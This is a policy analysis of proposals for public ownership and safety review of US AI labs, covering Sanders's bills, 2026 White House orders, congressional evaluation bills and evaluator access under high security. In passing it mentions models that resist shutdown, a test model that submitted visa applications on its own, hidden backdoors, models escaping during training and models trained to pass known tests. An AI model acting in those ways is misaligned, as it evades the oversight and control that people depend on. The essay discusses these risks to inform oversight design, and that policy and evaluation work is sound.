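Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay a one-time tax in newly created shares. A lab with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the lab. An investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. If the lab issued more shares later, including to employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number so that the public's stake stayed at half. The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including the class with extra votes that founders often use to keep control, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

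The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. That covers the leading labs and presumably Nvidia. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the tax probably reaches well beyond the industry's leaders.

Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business. The bill would also forbid an AI company from sharing directors with any organization outside the industry, which could accidentally weaken safety review at OpenAI. Since 2025 a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has had the power to halt the company's releases. The foundation shares most of its directors with the company, and the ban might apply to it.

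The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the ones in Norway and Alaska. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year could give every American more than $1,000. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. But 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the fund would get only half of each dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 together paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit yet, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which also describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

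### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and choose the public's directors. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They couldn't own AI shares, and they couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

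In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders says one seat is for "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former product manager at an AI lab could fill the seat after two years away from the industry.

Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, and that ruling would probably undo the protection and let the president replace the commissioners, who would control half the votes at every major lab.

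### What a half-owner could demand

Suppose the public's fund has chosen five of a lab's ten directors. The lab is about to release a model, but an internal test suggests the model could help a novice break into the computers that run a power grid.

The fund's directors could ask to see the test report. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets directors examine a company's books and records for purposes related to their job. A test report would probably count as a record, but model weights might not, and most directors wouldn't know how to test a model.

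The directors could then propose delaying the release while METR tests the model. If the board split 5–5, the motion would fail and the release would go ahead, because executives normally decide when to release a model. Sanders says voting shares would let the public "stand up and say no", but half the votes can only block decisions that need board or shareholder approval, such as a merger.

With a sixth vote, the fund's directors could delay the release. The bill would require them to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and would bar other shareholders from suing them for putting those goals ahead of profit. This protection is the bill's most useful provision for safety, because a director who holds back a valuable product would otherwise have an obvious reason to fear a lawsuit.

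The fund might well get the sixth seat. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reports that Sanders promised "equal board representation" when he previewed the plan. But the bill tells the commission to win as many seats as its shares allow. In a contested board election, the candidates with the most votes usually win, and some shareholders never vote. A fund that always voted its full 50% stake could eventually choose the whole board. At a lab with a few large investors who all voted against it, the fund might never get past a tie. The public's power to delay a dangerous model could therefore depend on how many other shareholders vote.

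*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the AI plan of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, avoids this problem by calling for democratic control of half the board plus one.

Publishing the test result would also take a majority. Directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so the five couldn't publish it themselves. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but those wouldn't cover a board's argument about a release. It would also publish a yearly report on what happened in the boardroom, leaving out "material nonpublic information", meaning unpublished facts that would matter to an investor. These would usually include a failed safety test on a major product.

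The rule about the yearly report also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The report covers commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so under a literal reading the report would cover nobody. Sanders presumably meant the directors whom the commission chooses.

The bill would also forbid the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. This is a sensible protection against a government-run cartel, but it would probably also stop the commission from getting OpenAI and Anthropic to delay dangerous models at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse argued that labs find it hard to pause because a rival may overtake them. A shareholder with half of every lab would be unusually well placed to solve this problem, and Congress could let the commission do so by adding an exception for safety.

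The bill is still better for outside evaluators than a secret government laboratory. The labs would remain separate companies and the bill would not classify their work, so METR and the UK AI Security Institute could keep testing models by agreement with the labs.

### Trump's partnership

Trump's version would be voluntary. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner in the industry. Lichtenberg reported that the stakes might be in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opens with Trump's remark that he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on economics.

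By July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Trump's earlier deals give some idea of what the terms could be. The Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 20 companies in which his administration has acquired stakes since 2025. Two of them show how much the terms can vary:

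- **Intel.** In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.
- **US Steel.** Two months earlier, the government got a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters.

A government stake on the same terms as the one in Intel would do nothing for safety review. A golden share could help a lot if it let the government delay a release and send in outside testers, and it would cost shareholders much less than Sanders's tax. But if it were like the one in US Steel, only the president could use it, and he could also use it to speed up a release or keep testers out.

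### Ackerman's case for taking the companies

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" shouldn't control. He begins with a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which isn't quite fair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, and California's 2025 AI safety law uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk. But he has a point that a company shouldn't set the threshold for its own products.

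Many readers on Instagram thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wrote that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory".

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government seize property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's approval. Congress could pass a new law to take over the AI labs, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which could run to trillions of dollars for companies this valuable.

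Ackerman complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs", and can't tell whether the people inside are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Nationalization could help, because journalists could use the Freedom of Information Act to request a lab's records, which they can't do while it is private, and congressional auditors could examine it. However, the Act exempts classified records, and a government that agreed with Ackerman that AI was a weapon of mass destruction would have a strong reason to classify nearly everything. Ackerman also worries about the industry embedding itself in the "Security State", and nationalization could hand the labs to security officials.

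### The five questions

| Proposal | Who reviews | Access | Independent of | Power to stop work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Directors chosen by the commission | Company records | Private shareholders, but probably not the president | Only with a majority of the board | Shareholder votes; test results only if the board agrees |
| Trump's partnership | No terms released | No terms released | Not the president | No terms released | No terms released |
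| Full nationalization | Whoever the government appoints | Full, as owner | The former owners, but not the government | Complete | What the government doesn't classify |

### When the owner is also the overseer

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't stay neutral towards companies it partly owns. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes him saying that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. It can also prosecute them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would profit from helping the company grow. Under Sanders's bill, the government's stake in that company would be worth $1.5 trillion. If a safety delay cut the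 company's value by a tenth, the public would lose $150 billion.

The US has tried something similar with offshore oil. The Minerals Management Service collected the government's share of the revenue and also inspected the rigs. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and a presidential commission found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. The government then gave the two jobs to different agencies.

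Adam Thierer argues more broadly against government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to small stakes as well as full ownership, because either would require officials to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes to share the money from AI and general regulations to deal with the risks. The government would then oversee the labs without owning them, but the labs' owners would remain free to choose their own directors.

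David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about political control. According to Fortune (2026), he said nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He also warned of a "central government AI" with power over information and behaviour, which he thought the government could turn against conservatives. China's regulator already tests whether models give politically acceptable answers, so an official with half the votes might plausibly describe a political demand as a safety measure.

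Supporters can reply that private owners have the same financial interest in releasing a model, and usually no duty to put public safety first. This is a good answer about the board, where replacing some of the investors' directors with directors who represent the public could hardly make the conflict of interest worse. It doesn't address DeHaven's concern about outside regulators, because a president, unlike a private shareholder, can tell CAISI to be lenient with a lab.

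The bill also bans using the fund to rescue failing AI companies. This partly addresses Kimball's concern, in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), that the government would have an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. But Congress could still rescue them with other money, and voters who received $1,000 a year from the fund might want Congress to do so.

El-Sayed cites Norway's stake in the oil company Equinor as a precedent for the plan. Norway owns about two-thirds of Equinor, but a separate agency inspects its platforms and can order work to stop. So a state can own a dangerous industry and still regulate it, if it keeps ownership and regulation separate. El-Sayed also cites state commissions that can veto utilities' decisions. This example supports regulation rather than public ownership, because the commissions can overrule power companies without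 owning them.

### Sanders's bill to pause AI

Sanders proposed a regulator of this kind three months after the ownership bill. On September 23 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Companies would need its approval before deploying an advanced model. People who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison.

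This is much closer to safety review than anything in the ownership bill. The department could examine a model during training and stop its release without winning a board vote, and it could pause every lab at once. It would own no shares, so it would have no financial stake in the result. But its head would be a cabinet member whom the president could fire at any time. A board of AI experts would give independent advice but have no power to make decisions. In their summary, Sanders and Casar don't mention publishing test results or giving outside evaluators access.

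The proposed ban's definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include systems that merely match people across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is roughly what most people mean by AGI, and the best current models may already come close to it. The ban would apply to any "person or entity". If that includes the government, it would rule out a national AGI project.

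Several lab employees endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

If Congress passed both of Sanders's bills, one body would hold the public's shares and another would regulate the labs, much as in Norway. But the same president would appoint the leaders of both, and a long pause would cut a payment that every American had come to expect.

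## What the US government has set up since 2025

Congress has passed neither of Sanders's bills, and no American AGI project is publicly known. But in November 2025 the Trump administration started a science programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. In 2026 it also began deciding, mostly in private, when companies could release some of their new models. Both give some idea of how the administration handles safety review when it designs the process itself.

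### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for American science. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared its scale to the Apollo program's.

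The order doesn't mention AGI. The Energy Department would connect its supercomputers with cloud services and the government's scientific data, which Trump calls the world's largest collection. Researchers in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors would use the combined system to train models for their fields and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of the work. The energy secretary runs the mission and can hand its daily operations to a political appointee.

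An agent that plans biology experiments could help someone make a pathogen, even if it were far from AGI. The order also directs the department to look for federal laboratories where an AI could direct robots, and to consider what "technical and operational standards" those laboratories would need. The instruction to consider standards is the closest thing in the order to a safety rule. The order contains nothing about models that deceive people or escape control. It doesn't require a safety test before researchers use a model or give any independent body the right to examine one.

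The department had people who could have helped write such rules. In 2024 its nuclear weapons agency began testing whether Anthropic's Claude would reveal nuclear secrets.

The order gives security much more attention. The platform must meet government rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The secretary must set "uniform and stringent" standards for outsiders who use its data, models or computers, and apply "the highest standards of vetting" to everyone who wants access. But the order doesn't classify the mission as a whole, so much of the science could stay open.

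The mission is also open to partners with expertise in AI or science. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. METR has relevant expertise too, but the order describes partnerships that "support and enhance" the mission, which may not suit an evaluator that sometimes has to recommend that a project stop.

The order's "user facility" partnerships would suit evaluators better. The department's national laboratories run these facilities, such as powerful X-ray sources, where tens of thousands of outside scientists work each year. Scientists apply for time, and those who plan to publish usually pay nothing. The department could let safety researchers apply to test the mission's models in the same way, which would be close to the testbeds Hammond wanted.

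Each year the secretary must report to the president on the platform's abilities, users, scientific results and partnerships. The required topics don't include accidents or safety tests. The order doesn't require the department to publish the report or send it to Congress. Congress can still ask questions when it funds the mission, and the GAO can audit the mission.

The order gave the department until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The first annual report was due on November 24. The department did not have to tell the public whether it met either deadline.

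### Thirty days with a new model

The administration wrote its rules for private models in response to fears about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House responded by drafting an order. Trump declined to sign one version on May 21 and cancelled an event with technology executives. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). A leaked draft had given the government 90 days with a new model before release, but the version he signed on June 2 gives it up to 30 days.

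The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up the NSA's classified tests and voluntary early access. Liu criticized the order for leaving no outside experts to catch errors. It limits the tests to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a bioweapon but had only mediocre hacking ability wouldn't qualify for early government access. CAISI's parent agency, which has more experience testing for other dangers, only has to be consulted about the tests' design.

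The order could also make outside evaluators' work harder. After the government has had access to a model, it helps the company choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order says their early access should help protect critical infrastructure, so a bank or a hospital would be a more natural choice than METR. METR could presumably still test the model under its own agreement with the company, but it might have to wait until the government had finished, which could leave it little time before the release.

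Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That could include independent researchers, but officials decide what is appropriate. The order also provides for nondisclosure terms to protect the companies.

Trump issued a second directive on June 6, about the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the two directives as a turn towards caution. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the second directive tells agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure it is "robust, steerable, controllable". A government AGI project would presumably have to meet this standard too, but the agencies using the systems may themselves judge whether they meet it.

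### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the first order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the move a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from Americans too, presumably because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship. The models came back on July 1.

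A ban on foreigners would also apply to many of the people who check models. Unless the department made an exception, neither the UK AI Security Institute nor METR's foreign staff could have tested Fable during those 19 days.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. The administration allowed a broad release on July 8.

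In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The June order says it doesn't authorize any mandatory licence, but a company that has watched a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request.

Conner's argument seems right about how the companies now behave, though two cases from one summer don't show that they need permission every time. The bigger problem is that this system lacks most of what makes licensing useful. When the government licenses a drug or a reactor, it publishes the requirements and gives a decision that the applicant can challenge. The framework here remains secret, even though journalists and the Protect Democracy Project have asked for it. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has been allowed to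 read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute may no longer be able to test American models before release.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had ignored the risks for so long that they hadn't hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the outcome an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

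In an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the president holding this power alone and using it in secret, because a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

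Under present law, a company might have trouble getting a court to help, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual law for challenging agencies. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that judges would quickly block any permit system that had no basis in a statute, and notes that the June order doesn't cite one. But export controls have a statutory basis, so the Commerce Department can use them to put pressure on companies even if the courts would never let it openly run a licensing system.

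### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration tried a softer approach when Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the audits are supposed to be independent, but the accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

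The accord's promise of independent audits is worth having, and neither the Genesis order nor the June order includes such a promise. But a company that disliked its auditor's findings could legally leave the accord.

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. He said it would coordinate the government's efforts to lead the world in AI but not what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out. It has four leaders:

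- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the defence official who threatened uncooperative labs with export controls
- Scott Kupor, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, 2026. That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

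Michael is to build a system for labs to report hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Early warning would be useful, but a lab might hesitate to report a problem to an official who also buys AI for the Pentagon and has threatened the industry.

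The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover threats to computer systems and essential services, biological risks and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The part on model control could cover loss of control, which the June order's tests leave out.

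The public may not see the results. The council has usually published its reports, and federal law requires advisory committees to make their records available, with exceptions for classified material. So at least part of the risk report should become public. That law doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of government officials, so the task force could keep its conclusions private.

Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That would let outsiders comment on policy, but they can't judge a model they haven't been able to test.

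Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, a body of this kind for stockbrokers. FINRA has its own examiners and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. An AI version could employ people who know how to test models, and its examiners would not work for the president. But the companies would fund it, so the government would need to watch it closely, as the commission does with FINRA.

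### The cryptography findings

On December 2, 2026, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters couldn't reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

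Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets by then.

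The labs named no algorithm, won't publish their methods, and have restricted access to the findings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The findings came from safety review, in which the labs test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. One test produced an alarming result, and the labs and the government decided together how much to tell everyone else.

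They had a good reason, because a published method could help attackers before banks and hospitals had time to change their systems. Even the labs won't finish moving to the newer standards until the first half of 2027. Defenders can switch without knowing how the attack works. The labs do publish some of this work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that didn't affect systems in use, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

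Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the labs' statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. Because the research is secret, outsiders can't check this and have to trust the labs and the government.

Britain's cybersecurity agency provided one partial check, though it depended on what the Americans chose to show it. After a US briefing, the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A government that doesn't answer to Washington was therefore able to review a secret result and publish a short conclusion without revealing the method, and an outside evaluator of an AGI project could do the same.

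The NSA wanted to go further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs didn't announce a pause in their statement.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the labs quote, argued that week against slowing such research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but warns against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American labs stopped looking, someone else could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret.

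Goldwasser's argument is strong when defenders can fix the problem, as they can here by changing standards. It is weaker for research into dangers that have no fix, where a discovery mostly helps attackers. It also supports continuing the research without addressing who gets to see it. The NSA could accept the argument and still want a small cleared team to do the work, which would leave two private labs with something like the Manhattan Project's compartments.

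### The five questions

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Access | Independent of | Power to stop work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Nobody named for AI safety | Vetted users and partners can use the platform | Nobody specified | The energy secretary runs it | The annual report goes to the president |
| June 2026 testing | The NSA and other agencies | Unreleased models for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | The companies, but not the president | None in the order; export controls in practice | Classified tests and nondisclosure terms |
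| White House accord | The companies and independent auditors | What the companies allow | The government; independence from the companies isn't guaranteed by law | No legal power | No legal duty to publish |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials, with a report from the president's science advisers | What the labs report | The companies, but not the president | None announced | The advisers' report should be partly public |

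### Three bills that would give evaluators legal powers

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three larger proposals from members of Congress for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would stop advanced development outright, unlike Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. They differ in how much they would strengthen the evaluators.

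Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model that evaluators found dangerous, but it has no binding federal safety standards to measure the model against. Without fixed standards, evaluators and officials could respond to dangers nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law. However, a company could also argue that a danger was acceptable, and an official could agree.

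Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Evaluators would no longer have to rely on voluntary cooperation, because a company that refused a test would be unlikely to get approval. The act would also put into law much of what the administration did informally to Anthropic and OpenAI. But approval at release would come too late if a model escaped during training, and companies and agencies would not need approval for models they kept for their own use.

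The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would deal better with that problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a model during training and question its developers, whereas METR usually gets access for a limited time. The draft would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, similar to the limit Hastings-Woodhouse wanted on automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, which would give them a financial reason to listen to the evaluators. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given how much the models changed during 2026.

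The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants in a similar way. Michael Peck, whose warning about Diablo Canyon the commission rejected, had been one of these inspectors. Inspectors who spend years at one site learn things that a visitor would miss, but they can also become too friendly with the staff, so the commission rotates them between sites. It also publishes most of their inspection reports. Requiring AI evaluators' reports to be made public, with the dangerous details removed, would greatly improve outside scrutiny.

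The evaluators inside the companies would work for the government, so under all three proposals they would probably ultimately answer to the president. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to protect the head of a new regulator from being fired. But none of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Even if a president told the federal regulator to be lenient with large developers, California could therefore keep enforcing its 2025 law, which requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

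All three proposals cover companies. They would matter for a national AGI project run through contracts, as Kuiken imagined, because the contractors would still be companies answerable to evaluators. They might not cover a government laboratory unless Congress explicitly included it. None of the three is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

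## Whether the security requirements leave room for outside evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and they could get security clearances as other officials do. METR's staff work for neither the government nor the labs. A national AGI project could refuse to let them in because China might learn something through them. That would be a good reason if evaluators needed the same things that spies want, but their needs overlap less than one might expect.

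### What the highest level of security protects

The Harrises want level 5 security for their project. This is the top of a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They started with the attackers. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. The five levels follow from that:

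| Level | Whom a lab at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same states, when the weights are a top priority |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the level 5 attacker as an organization of 1,000 or more people who can spend years on one target, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware. A first detailed standard for this level, the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aims for protection that "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker, so even the top level doesn't guarantee security.

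The usual security measures are networks with no outside connection, vetted and monitored staff, guarded sites, and as few copies of the weights as possible. Aschenbrenner would put all the project's researchers in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. But Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organization in one is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most work at a lab doesn't require anyone to read the full model's weights, so he expects the strictest rules to apply only to the small groups who work with them directly.

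Nevo's distinction helps evaluators, because someone who types questions into a model inside a guarded data centre doesn't need a copy of it and can't leave with one.

A lab's research methods are harder to protect than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the five levels to research methods and identified 44 ways to attack those methods. They are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Because evaluators talk with researchers and look at their screens, security and evaluation conflict much more over how the lab trained a model than over the model itself.

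### What evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the numbers behind the answers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data. With "white-box" access, they can examine and change everything inside the model.

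Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find things that they would miss by only asking it questions. If a model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, questions alone may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. Testing a version without the safety training would settle this, and Charnock and colleagues count that as black-box access because nobody has to look inside the model. But questions are a poor way to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Charnock and colleagues think that reading the whole training dataset wouldn't make up for this weakness, so a project couldn't offer outsiders more documents instead of deeper access.

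Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat the ones that went wrong.

A model that is safe in a test can also be dangerous if handled carelessly, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the organization too. Auditors would receive incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computing power, and could interview staff. The computing records could reveal a large model that nobody had mentioned to the auditors.

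Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors take much of what a company tells them on trust. At the second, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and could catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results. An audit at the third level should catch most deliberate concealment, and one at the fourth should hold up even if a rich and determined organization tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the fourth level isn't feasible yet.

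An audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. A project on the scale of the original Manhattan Project would spend about $150 billion a year, so these costs would hardly be an obstacle.

Finally, evaluators need to be able to report what they find, including criticism, or they will be of little use to anyone outside. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

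### Matching the two lists

| What evaluators need | Security measure in the way | Could a secured room and cleared staff meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | No outside network | Yes, from a terminal on site |
| Versions without safeguards | Few copies | Yes, if they stay on the project's computers |
| A look inside the model | Few people near the weights | Mostly, through software that keeps the weights in place |
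| Training records | Compartments | Yes, for a few people, with some risk of leaks |
| Staff interviews | Compartments and monitoring | Yes, though staff may be less frank |
| Computing power | All work stays on guarded sites | Yes, if the project spares some |
| Time | Slow clearances | Yes, if the clearances come first |
| Choice of reviewers | Vetting | No, the government decides who is eligible |
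| Replication by others | Few copies, few people | Only by another cleared team |
| The right to report | Classification | Only what the government approves |

The security measures interfere with every need on the list, but a secured room meets most of those needs. It might even improve on what evaluators have now by keeping their tests hidden from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a test environment that the developer can't watch, so that it can't train the next model to pass the same tests. A national project would want to watch everything its visitors did, in case one of them was a spy. It could satisfy both demands by having a separate security agency watch the evaluators and forbidding that agency to share the tests with the people building the model.

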